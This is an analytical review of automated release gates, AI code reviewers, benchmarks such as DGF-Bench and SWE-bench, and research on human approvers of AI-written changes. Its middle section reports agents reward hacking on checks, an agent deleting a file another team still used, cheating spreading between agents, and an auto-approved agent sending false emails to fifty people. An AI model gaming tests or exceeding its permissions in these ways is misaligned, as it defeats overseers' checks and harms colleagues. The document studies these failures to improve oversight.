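Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate compares records, which ordinary software does well. Canale tested whether AI models can do the review itself. His benchmark, DGF-Bench, is named after the "Digital Governance Framework", his term for a company's connected review gates. A program generated 300 fictional projects to buy, integrate or build software, and each went through five or six gates, such as legal, security and architecture.

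At every gate, the model received the policy as executable rules and the relevant facts in a structured summary. It had to choose one of Canale's five decisions, identify exactly the right problems and remedies, quote its evidence word for word, and stay within its authority. It failed the gate if it got any of these wrong.

The 300 projects contained 1,700 gates, or about 5.67 each. If a model passes each gate independently with probability *p*, it completes a project with probability *p*^5.67. For DeepSeek's model, this is 0.742^5.67, or about 18%.

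| Reviewer | Gates passed | Whole projects predicted | Whole projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 75% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 35% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.2% | 18% | 24.7% |
| Rules program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three models did better than predicted because their failures tended to fall in the same projects, leaving more of the others free of errors. Canale warns against multiplying gate rates because doing so assumes that failures are independent, which nobody has established. The calculation is still useful because the pass rate for single gates can obscure how many projects contain an error. Even the model that passed 95% of gates made an error in almost a quarter of the projects.

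Most of these errors involved evidence. Gemini reached the correct decision at all of its 1,694 scored gates, and its 85 failures were all in the supporting quotations. It failed one gate because it gave two correct values in the opposite order from the source. When Canale relaxed the scoring to accept such differences, Gemini passed 99.1% of gates and 95.0% of whole projects. A company that needs exact quotations in its records could have software copy them.

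Only two of more than 5,000 reviews ended in a wrong approval. Luna approved a contract that lacked a required data-processing agreement. DeepSeek's model submitted a placeholder "go" when it was forced to finish, although the project should have been refused. To prevent the second mistake, a gate should never treat an unfinished review as an approval.

The models were also less consistent than one would expect from their averages. Canale ran 15 of the projects three more times with each model. Gemini passed nine of them on all three attempts, Luna three and DeepSeek none.

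Gemini's clean record on approvals is partly due to the surrounding software, which rejected 466 of the model's 864 requests to approve a project conditionally.

The rules program passed every gate using the same facts and policy, with no model fees. It had an advantage because its rules also determined the correct answers. Still, a company that can write its criteria as rules and keep the facts in a structured form has little reason to use an AI model to apply those rules. A model would be more useful for extracting facts from untidy documents, which this benchmark did not test.

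A better model won't help if the documents it reviews lack the facts needed for the decision. Canale created two versions of a project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. The correct decision was "go" for one and "rework" for the other, because the supplier's background check, recorded in a separate data file, had a different result in each version. No reviewer, human or AI, could get both right from the Word documents alone.

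DGF-Bench measures how well a reviewer follows a policy. It can't show whether the policy is sensible, whether a real company's files contain the necessary facts, or whether the approved projects would have worked.

### When an automated gate saves work

A high success rate doesn't reveal how much human work a gate removes, because people usually keep the difficult cases. By Canale's accounting, automation saves work only if

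φη + (1 − φ)μ + *r* + *b*ₐ < 1 + *b*ₕ

Every term is relative to the time that people spent handling cases before automation:

- φ is the share of that time spent on the cases that people will still handle.
- η is how long those cases take now, relative to before.
- μ is the share of the old time that people still spend on the other cases, for instance to check the AI's work.
- *r* is extra time spent correcting mistakes.
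- *b*ₐ and *b*ₕ are the time spent on upkeep after and before automation.

Suppose a gate sends 20% of cases to people, and these cases used to take twice as long as the average case. They accounted for 40% of the total time, so φ is 0.4. If they now take 50% longer because the reviewer must also work out what the AI did, they alone take 60% of the old total time.

Suppose also that checking the other cases takes a quarter of the time that handling them used to take, which adds 15%. Corrections add 5%, and upkeep, which the old process didn't need, adds 10%. The total is 90% of the old work, a saving of only 10%. If the checks take half the old time instead, the total rises to 105%, which is more work than before even though people fully handle only one case in five.

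Canale's illustration starts with 140 full-time staff and keeps the division of cases fixed. Depending on the other assumptions, the company then needs from 44 to 169 staff. He invented these inputs and has not measured the result at any company, so the formula shows what a company should measure but does not predict the results.

### Passing tests and acceptable code

The most common automated gate requires a change to pass its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether passing tests makes a change acceptable. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects with automated tests to check solutions. It asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches from three of the projects. The reviewers didn't know whether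 a person or an AI had written each patch.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a full score, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests.

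Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions, which customers would never notice. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. In the online shop, a fix might pass a test for double shipping charges and still break gift vouchers if no test covers them.

METR doesn't conclude that AI agents can't produce acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected patch. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated tools. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate for current models may be quite different. The more durable finding is that a patch must meet different standards to pass tests and to satisfy maintainers.

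Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions, which amounts to at least 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers had earlier reviewed some failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. The results probably differ because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have faulty tests.

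FrontierCode, a later benchmark, is designed to correct both kinds of error. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, it checks whether a patch runs and whether it follows the conventions of the surrounding code. It also uses an AI model to adapt the tests to valid alternative solutions. Cognition, which makes both FrontierCode and the coding agent Devin, reports 81% fewer misclassifications than on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. A company could combine the same methods at its own gate, but it would also need to check the AI model that adapts the tests.

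None of these studies followed a patch into a live system. A maintainer can reject code that would have worked or accept code that later fails.

### AI reviewers on real changes

AI reviewers might catch some of what tests miss. Companies already rely on them heavily. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform.

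Early results were poor. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight leading models from early 2026 on 350 pull requests from open-source projects. When the models saw only the edits, they found between 15% and 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. This measure treats the human comments as the answer key, so a model gets no credit for finding a real fault that every human missed.

GitHub's benchmark draws its answers from more than one source, which should reduce this problem. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced it in October with a set of pull requests chosen to represent those on GitHub, which matters because a reviewer that does well on a few famous projects may do worse on an ordinary company's code. But GitHub sells one of the products that the benchmark measures, so results from outside the company would be stronger evidence.

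GitHub has since begun to combine reviewers in Copilot's new Max tier, which has eight AI agents examine the same change and merges their findings into one review (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). On a three-dollar budget, mixing different models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*). The mixture eliminated about an eighth of the misses but still missed a third of the critical bugs, so different models evidently overlook many of the same bugs.

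An AI judge can also look more dependable than it is. Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two older OpenAI models could tell whether source documents supported an answer, using 1,200 answers for each model. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the cheaper model, gpt-4.1-nano, scored 0.60, although all its replies were in the correct format. The stronger gpt-4o scored 0.78 overall, but between 0.62 and 0.88 depending on the subject. A company therefore can't assume that a judge that works on one kind of document will work on another.

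Zeloni and colleagues also simulated releases in which the new version was worse than the old one. Their statistical gate promoted between 22% and 35% of these, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive gate.

Such benchmarks measure whether a reviewer detects a fault, but in a working pipeline people may soon start ignoring a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

### Agents that cheat

The tests described so far used software with unintentional mistakes. An agent can also pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

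Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. The same model led DGF-Bench and made no wrong approvals there. The tasks were very different, and in DGF-Bench the software blocked actions that the model had no authority to take. Even so, a good score as a reviewer under tight controls is evidently a poor predictor of how a model behaves as an agent with more freedom.

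Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A test suite would not catch this, because the agent did free up the space, but a gate that required permission to delete other teams' files would.

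*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the concern that such behaviour could be worse when more is at stake. The concern is reasonable, but the published rates don't measure this. They also don't show what share of a company's pull requests contain a cheat, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to see whether agents would take a shortcut. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for a company to judge how closely the scenarios resemble its own work.

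The wording of a gate's conditions may encourage agents to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. After agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

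Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents. Of the agents who saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents who had previously been shown a cheat that passed, but only 32% among agents who had been shown an empty record. These experiments showed agents their teammates' work directly, which may exaggerate how quickly cheating would spread in an ordinary codebase. But coding agents read old pull requests for guidance. If the online shop's gate blocks a cheat but leaves the code in a closed pull request, the next agent may find it and try it again.

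## Studies of people who approve AI-written changes

Companies usually respond to the weaknesses of automated gates by having a person approve changes at the end of the pipeline. That person helps only if they can recognize a bad change and stop it. Most research on whether approvers do this relies on public pull requests, which record what people clicked and wrote but not what they read.

### Conditions for effective oversight

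Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and ask what the person doing it needs. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work offers only a "pseudo-option". At the online shop, the release lead has causal power if her "no" blocks every route to the live system.
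- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies. This doesn't require perfect knowledge, but "the tests passed" is probably too little.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may fail this condition simply because the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive.
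- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. An approver whose main aim is to clear the queue before lunch does not.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective when they also have fitting intentions. An approver who can't see the evidence or stop the release is therefore a poor safeguard and also the wrong person to blame. An engineer who has every means of checking a change but doesn't care to use them is still fully responsible, despite being an ineffective safeguard.

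Sterz and colleagues did not test their conceptual framework. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, turns it into an experiment in which a team rejects a change in a sealed-off environment, disables each component that the gate depends on, and checks whether the change goes through anyway. Her own approval queue failed this kind of audit because missing components let scripts run without waiting for a person. Causal power is probably the easiest of the four conditions to test and repair, because the others depend on the approver's time, knowledge and motives.

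### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

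A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to evade, since any token human involvement satisfies it. Letting people overrule algorithms works badly because they often do so at the wrong times. US judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. London police instead trusted the technology too much, judging face-recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. Requiring meaningful human input is also unreliable, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less, persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

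Green also objects that these policies shift blame onto operators, because agency leaders can praise an algorithm when it works and discipline the operator when it doesn't. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which the overseer cannot check at the time. Jarmak points out that a code reviewer, by contrast, can inspect the exact edits, run the tests, read the history and delay the merge. Sterz and colleagues call the general evidence mixed and cite operators who did catch automated errors. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply directly to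 code review. His burden of proof still applies, so a company that counts human approval as a safeguard should be able to show that its approvers catch faults.

### What makes people check

Several experiments that Jarmak reviews suggest that people check more when checking takes less effort. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), participants relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers were easier to check or the consequences of an error were more obvious. Explanations helped only when they made checking easier or the consequences more obvious.

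Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interface steps that force people to think before they accept an AI's answer. Unlike explanations, these steps reduced overreliance among the 199 participants, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective steps the worst ratings, so a company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction would probably leave them out. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) found in a pathology study that time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but no more frequent.

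None of these experiments asked reviewers to assess an agent's pull request. Jarmak warns that nearly all the evidence on oversight predates agents that work alone for long periods, and that researchers often assume, without testing, that the evidence applies to such agents. Even careful code reviewers disagree with one another, as METR found when maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had already merged.

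If a company requires approvers to record what they checked, the experiments suggest asking about something specific. For a change to shipping charges, for example, a shop could ask which customers will now pay a different amount and which test shows it.

### Pull requests without comments

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared agents' pull requests with others from the same popular GitHub projects over the same period. They counted how many received no comment or review from any person other than the one who opened them. They also split contributors by whether any line of the project's code was theirs just before the first AI-co-authored pull request arrived.

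| Who opened the pull request | Number merged | Merged without feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|
| An agent, through a bot account | 4,751 | 2% |
| A person with an agent, no prior code in the project | 13,618 | 87% |
| A person with an agent, some prior code | 5,645 | 60% |
| A person, no agent identified, no prior code | 80,396 | 23% |
| A person, no agent identified, some prior code | 59,646 | 15% |

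The abstract gives "approximately 80%" for people without prior code. That matches the figure for all AI-co-authored pull requests (79%), but the paper's counts for people without prior code give 87%. These pull requests were merged after a little over four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for those from people without prior code who used no identified agent.

The counting rule probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 87%. When an engineer directs an agent, the engineer's comments count as feedback from another person if the agent has its own account. They don't count if the agent works through the engineer's account, because the engineer then opened the pull request.

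Having no prior code in a project is also a poor proxy for being a stranger to it. Gao and colleagues measured ownership at a single date, so a maintainer who joined the project later counts as having none. They didn't merge accounts that belong to the same person. They suspect that people use agents mainly for easy tasks, which would need less discussion, but they didn't test this.

Someone with permission had to merge each of these changes, and often it was the person who had submitted it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that submitters did the merging themselves for 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. Merging one's own work was evidently common in open source before agents, and agents have made it more common.

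In many of these cases, one developer probably wrote the prompt, judged the result and merged it. This developer may be better able to judge the result than any outside reviewer, because they know what they asked for. But no second person looks for a mistake in the request. Familiarity can also make people check less carefully. In a study of 20 programmers by Barke and colleagues (2023), which Jarmak describes, those who believed they already understood the plan tended to check the AI's suggestions only lightly.

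### Why silence doesn't prove neglect

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) excluded agent pull requests with no human comments and inspected 717 of the rest by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Of the 364 that were merged, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had prompted a revision or corrected the code. Reviewers had visibly shaped another 15.4%, and the rest were unclear.

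A third of the 353 rejected pull requests had no visible reason for rejection. An automatic process may have closed some of these, but a person probably read others, disliked them and closed them without comment. If people can reject a change without comment, they can also read and approve one without comment. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) faced the same lack of stated reasons in *The Quiet Contributions*, which covers 4,762 agent pull requests with no comments. They examined the code for hints about why projects had accepted or rejected it.

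Engineers may also review changes before opening a pull request, by reading the edits in the agent's own window and asking for corrections there. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) gives some evidence of this unseen checking. Of 475 merged agent pull requests, 45.1% changed between submission and merging, most often to fix bugs. The other 54.9% needed no revision, close to the 58.5% for human pull requests. The 45.1% includes any change before the merge, whereas Peralta and colleagues counted only changes they could trace to a reviewer. Part of the difference between the two studies' figures probably comes from developers who checked their own agent's work and fixed it without comment, although the studies also covered different mixes of agents.

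The speed of a decision is also weak evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a change. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 71.5% were merged. The median time to a decision was less than an hour for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for those from Copilot. However, a reviewer can easily read a small change within an hour, and most of the 13 hours may be waiting time.

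Nachuma and Zibran also found that having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. But Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of merging for an agent's pull request and 2.7% higher odds for a human's. These results are compatible, since reviewers may choose to spend time on changes that look promising, and a long discussion of an agent's work may mean that it needs a lot of correction. Neither study shows that review causes a change to be merged.

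Developers report more care than the public traces suggest. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of survey respondents described deeper checks of AI-written code, such as running it locally or testing unusual cases, and 59.5% wanted things like a human rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner before they would review a change. People tend to overstate their diligence, but the survey and the traces can both be accurate if developers do much of their checking without leaving comments.

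All the repository studies cover public projects, and the largest used only popular ones. A company whose platform requires a second person's approval would get different figures. More importantly, these studies measure activity around a merge rather than the number of faults caught. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

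### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, the requests that an agent makes before it runs a command or edits a file. People often cite figures like this as proof of rubber-stamping, but the rate alone can't show that. If *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses, then:

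approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *d*)

An approval rate alone does not show whether a user stops dangerous requests. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests and approve 93% of them. The first receives 70 dangerous requests and refuses exactly those. The second receives 20 dangerous requests and approves them all, but refuses 70 harmless ones because she would rather do the task another way.

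A lower approval rate wouldn't settle whether human review is meaningful either. Green criticizes official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. He argues that pressing people to disagree more often doesn't help, because they tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases.

The misreading matters most when a company uses approval rates to decide how much freedom to give an agent. Jarmak describes a practitioner's proposal to let an agent perform a type of action without approval once people have approved about 95% of its requests for that action unmodified. Irreversible actions would always require human approval. If people have been approving requests without reading them, those approvals would still count as evidence that the agent deserves more trust.

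A company can measure how well approvers catch bad requests only if it knows which requests were bad. It could plant 20 known faults among ordinary changes in a test environment and count how many the approvers stop. Approval times can also help in extreme cases, such as when someone approves 2,000 changed lines after three seconds, which means they didn't read the lines unless they had already done so elsewhere.

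### The 4.5-minute review

Suppose the release lead has three hours a day for reviews and receives 40 changes. That leaves her 4.5 minutes for each.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that beyond some point such a workload leaves nobody responsible. In their terms, a person has authority over a decision if the organization recognizes them as the one who makes it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the change does and how it might fail, well enough to answer for it. For a decision *D* and any person or body *E*:

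vacuum(*D*) ⇔ occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E* ¬(authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ capacity(*E*, *D*))

The sign ∀ means "for every". There is a vacuum if the decision was made and nobody had both authority and capacity.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare *G*, the number of decisions that arrive in a given time, with *H*, the number a person can properly verify. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand what she approves. Once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor τ, she approves because the tests pass. They describe this as a sudden switch rather than a gradual decline. They don't measure τ, and argue that they don't need to because agents can always produce enough changes to exceed it.

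If every change needs a 15-minute review, the release lead can review only 12 of the day's 40 changes, so *G* is more than three times *H*. At least 28 changes would then go out under the name of someone who didn't understand them. But if 30 of the 40 are small corrections that take a minute each, she has 15 minutes for each of the other ten, and there is no vacuum. In both cases, she has an average of 4.5 minutes per change.

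The example also gives reason to doubt that reviewers switch suddenly to skimming. A busy reviewer can skim some changes and study others, and the model doesn't show that she would start skimming all of them at once. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, which excludes some of the 30 small corrections. The vacuum is a real possibility, but the ratio of changes to hours doesn't establish that it occurs.

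They also claim, more surprisingly, that adding automated checks makes matters worse. Each check gives the reviewer another green result, which is quicker to read than code, so she looks at the code less and gradually loses the habit. The experiments on overreliance suggest the opposite, since people verify more when verifying takes less effort. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the check. A test that lists every order whose shipping charge would change could save the release lead ten minutes of investigation, while one more green tick in a column of 60 just gives her another reason not to look at the code.

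### Who takes the blame

If one of the 40 changes fails, the record will show the release lead's name. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses that term for cases in which responsibility falls on someone who had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

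Whether the release lead is a crumple zone depends on facts that her approval record doesn't contain. On paper she has complete control, because she can refuse any change, but she lacks time to read them all, and her manager controls how much time she has. It is fair to blame her for approving 28 changes unread if she may leave them until tomorrow, but not if her manager expects all 40 by the evening.

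The earlier enforcement cases don't fit the pattern. The SEC faulted Knight Capital rather than the technician who missed a server. At TSB, Carlos Abarca had the authority to ask for an updated letter and almost two weeks to do it.

People who lack a real choice may also feel less responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those with one. This is evidence about how people feel and doesn't show whether they miss more faults. Still, a company that wants its approvers to feel responsible should probably make sure they can reject a change.

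*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) considers an approver who trusts a confident but misleading security report from an AI reviewer. Its proposed design lets only people merge changes and links each AI classification to the person who authorized it. Investigators would then always be able to identify that person, who would still have only 4.5 minutes for the review.

### Fewer approvals, tiered by risk

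Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. A company can limit the number of changes to what people can verify, hold someone responsible for batches or whole systems instead of single changes, or accept liability as an organization and let software decide. *The End of Code Review* (2026) favours something close to the third, arguing that agents should review changes and send people only those that are uncertain or high-risk. It accepts that automated approval leaves an accountability gap when a change causes harm, but says that ethical scrutiny belongs in software planning and in monitoring after release. This answer is incomplete because someone still has to explain why a particular change was released.

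A team can require fewer approvals without trusting agents completely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and change the system. It adds a compliance layer to enforce laws and contracts. A person who doesn't approve each small correction can still track how often such corrections fail and tighten the rules.

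Some experimental evidence supports concentrating attention. Jarmak reports that Kale and colleagues (2025) compared targeted escalation with blanket oversight in a test of agents that misbehave covertly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, targeting improved detection by about 15%. A 1% false-alarm rate would be harmless at the shop's release gate, where it means a false alarm every two or three days. But over a million agent actions, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and people would soon stop reading them.

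Older survey research is also evidence against adding layers of approval. DORA, a research programme on software delivery now part of Google, reported in 2019 that organizations that required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failed changes. The survey can't show cause and effect, since organizations may add approvals because they are already performing poorly. It also covered approval by people far from the work, not review by a colleague.

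DORA's later surveys explain why companies are reluctant to drop approvals now. In 2024, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput and less stable delivery. In 2025, it was associated with higher throughput but still with less stable delivery. These findings strengthen the case for a gate, but they don't show that a person should do the approving.

With tiering, an automated gate at the shop could release the 30 small corrections under rules that a named manager has approved. The release lead would spend 30 minutes on a random sample of three and have 15 minutes for each of the ten riskier changes. This would take the same three hours as skimming the small ones, but the records would be more accurate because her name would appear only on changes she had time to read. The manager would be responsible for the rules that let the others through.

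The weak point is the sorting. If three of the 30 "small" changes are actually risky, a random sample of three has only a 28% chance of including any of them. Over five such days, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 81%, if the release lead recognizes the problem when she sees it. By then, most of the misclassified changes will already be live.

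## Reports from working pipelines and outages

Pang and colleagues developed their single-use approval receipt for MewDesign, a commercial design product whose release pipeline is run by coding agents. Their account of the pipeline is unusually detailed, but all four authors work for the company, and the system's main designer also extracted and analysed the records.

### Five agents and three human gates

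Five agent "loops" divide the work at MewDesign. A loop starts when the project reaches a certain state, does one job, records the result on GitHub and stops. The loops don't send each other messages. Each one rereads the plan, the code and the test results before it acts, so it doesn't depend on another loop's summary.

| Loop | Job | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Issue Planner | Investigate a task and publish a versioned plan | Write code or approve its own plan |
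| Approved Builder | Write and test the planned code | Go beyond the plan or merge release branches |
| Preview Guardian | Review the pull request against the plan and the tests | Quietly rewrite unrelated branches |
| Test Release Controller | Merge the approved commit, deploy it to the test system and confirm that it runs | Deploy to production |
| Master Reconciler | Bring the records up to date after a production release | Merge or authorize that release |

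People decide at three gates. They approve an exact version of the plan, then an exact commit for the test system, and they carry out the final merge and the production release themselves. People also remain responsible for database migrations and changes to payment logic.

On 23 July 2026, Pang and colleagues counted the records that the system had left on GitHub in just over two days. They found 50 records across 26 work items: 14 plans, 17 notes of which loop was working on what, seven reviews, five test locks and seven reports of test evidence. A test lock ties a pull request to one commit before a person approves it for the test system.

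Three of the five locked pull requests went to the test system, and two stopped before the merge. For those three, the controller checked which version was running, because a deployment request had once succeeded before the running software changed. Pang and colleagues decline to call three out of five a success rate. They also did not track the changes afterwards, so the study can't show whether the gates stopped bad code or let some through.

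In the case described in most detail, the planner published its plan at 05:17. A reply at 05:59 contained the approval phrase along with other text. The system accepts only the exact phrase, so the builder had to wait until someone sent it at 08:03. The guardian recorded its review at 11:40, and the controller locked the commit at 12:42. An approval for that commit arrived at 13:52, and by 14:16 the controller had confirmed that the right version was running and had passed two tests.

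The whole sequence took 8 hours and 59 minutes, including almost four hours of waiting at the two human gates. Pang and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone spent reading. Readers also can't confirm from the names on the comments that a person gave each approval, because the automation shares a person's account.

At 14:59, a review for the production release led to a new commit. The lock, the approval and the test evidence all lapsed because they named the old commit. A replacement pull request for the test system followed two minutes later, and the guardian inspected it at 15:56. Its required tests had passed, but against an earlier state of the target branch. The guardian stopped the release instead of reusing the results, and people later completed the merge themselves.

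The exact-version rule worked here without anyone having to judge whether the new commit was close enough to the old one. But this is a single episode, and nobody attacked the gate or interrupted a loop halfway through to see whether it would recover. Some prohibitions in the table exist only in the agents' written instructions, so an agent that ignored its instructions might violate them.

### Fixed rules at Salesforce

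Salesforce has taken people out of most release decisions in its AI Cloud division. Release managers there used to check dashboards and chat threads by hand, which took hours or days. Tumushabe, in *How Automated Release Approvals Slashed Deployment Latency to Seconds Across 800 Releases*, describes their replacement, a system called Luminary, which approves a healthy release in seconds. It uses fixed rules, not an AI model's judgement, and checks that:

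- the service's live availability meets its target;
- the service has passed the tests that Salesforce calls FIT;
- an escalation policy is in place, so that an alert will reach someone if the service fails;
- the services it depends on, and those that depend on it, meet their own thresholds.

Luminary sends releases that fail a check to manual review. It also looks for an approved change request before a change moves to the government cloud. It attaches the list of commits and a link to the deployment run to each release, which should help an investigator find out what was live when something broke.

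Apart from the tests, these rules concern the health of the services, not the content of the change. At the online shop, a fix that charged customers twice for shipping would pass if no test covered it, because the servers would still be healthy.

Tumushabe names the team that built Luminary, but not who sets the thresholds or who must explain a bad release that met them. This omission matters more than it did under the old process, when people could at least ask a release manager. A company that copies the design should name an owner for each version of the rules.

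Luminary had 800 releases according to the headline and nearly 600 release workflows according to the text. Neither figure shows how many releases went wrong before or after the change. The account is good evidence that fixed rules can get rid of a queue, but the only evidence it gives that releases became safer is the company's assurance.

### An approval queue that failed its audit

Jarmak built her approval queue to reserve certain decisions for people, but it let some scripts run without approval when a component was missing. It also assembled commands without checking that they matched what the person had reviewed. The system could therefore have run a different command from the one the reviewer approved, and the record would still have shown a valid approval.

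Another of her systems required a reproducible failure before anyone could change the code. A hook enforced the rule, but it relied on another program and enforced nothing when that program was missing. The project documented this gap and didn't count the hook as protection.

A hook can instead block every change when something it needs is missing. But then one missing program can halt all work, and an engineer with an urgent fix may be tempted to switch the gate off.

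Jarmak's system for coordinating several agents puts changes through repeated AI review before a person sees them. One pull request had reached its sixth review with a score of 950 out of 1,000, against a passing score of 850. She never measured whether this saved the maintainers' attention or how many defects escaped.

A gate that allows unlimited resubmission is weaker than its score suggests, because each attempt gives a bad change another chance to pass. If a model wrongly passes a bad change 10% of the time and its errors are independent, six attempts give that change a 47% chance of getting through. Real errors probably aren't independent, and an agent may improve the code between attempts, so the actual risk may differ.

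These are one engineer's systems, so we can't tell from them how common such faults are. They are worth reporting because the queue looked conservative and its author had designed it to be.

### Inside a Google team

In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes one team's experience of reviewing AI-written code in Google's Office of the CTO. One of her pull requests was so large that no single reviewer could grasp it. The team tried to split it, but the pieces depended on one another and reviewers in different time zones delayed them. By the end of the week the main branch was broken.

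The team then changed its gates so that a reviewer can approve a pull request on condition that the tests pass, which avoids 12-hour delays between time zones. Each pull request also comes with an AI-written guide to what it changes, what it might break and how risky it is. Reviewers have stopped arguing about style in disposable code and now concentrate on the overall design.

Conditional approval is sensible if the code stays the same. But if the tests fail and an agent rewrites the code until they pass, the reviewer has only approved an earlier version. Boonstra doesn't explain what happens then. Under an exact-version rule, the approval would lapse and the delay would return.

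Boonstra reports that developers on her team began to click "Approve" reflexively when faced with a constant stream of small requests. Her account is more direct evidence of rubber-stamping than an approval rate, because she watched it happen, though she gives no numbers. The team's response includes quiet hours, so that requests don't arrive in the evenings and at weekends.

She also describes a failure of her own. She had set Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to approve every action automatically, and asked it to create a button for an email agent. With no approval gate to stop it, Antigravity's browser clicked the button and connected to an obsolete version of the email agent that had no safeguards. Fifty colleagues received false emails. She now uses a policy engine that checks permission before any tool runs, and the team has removed the old agents.

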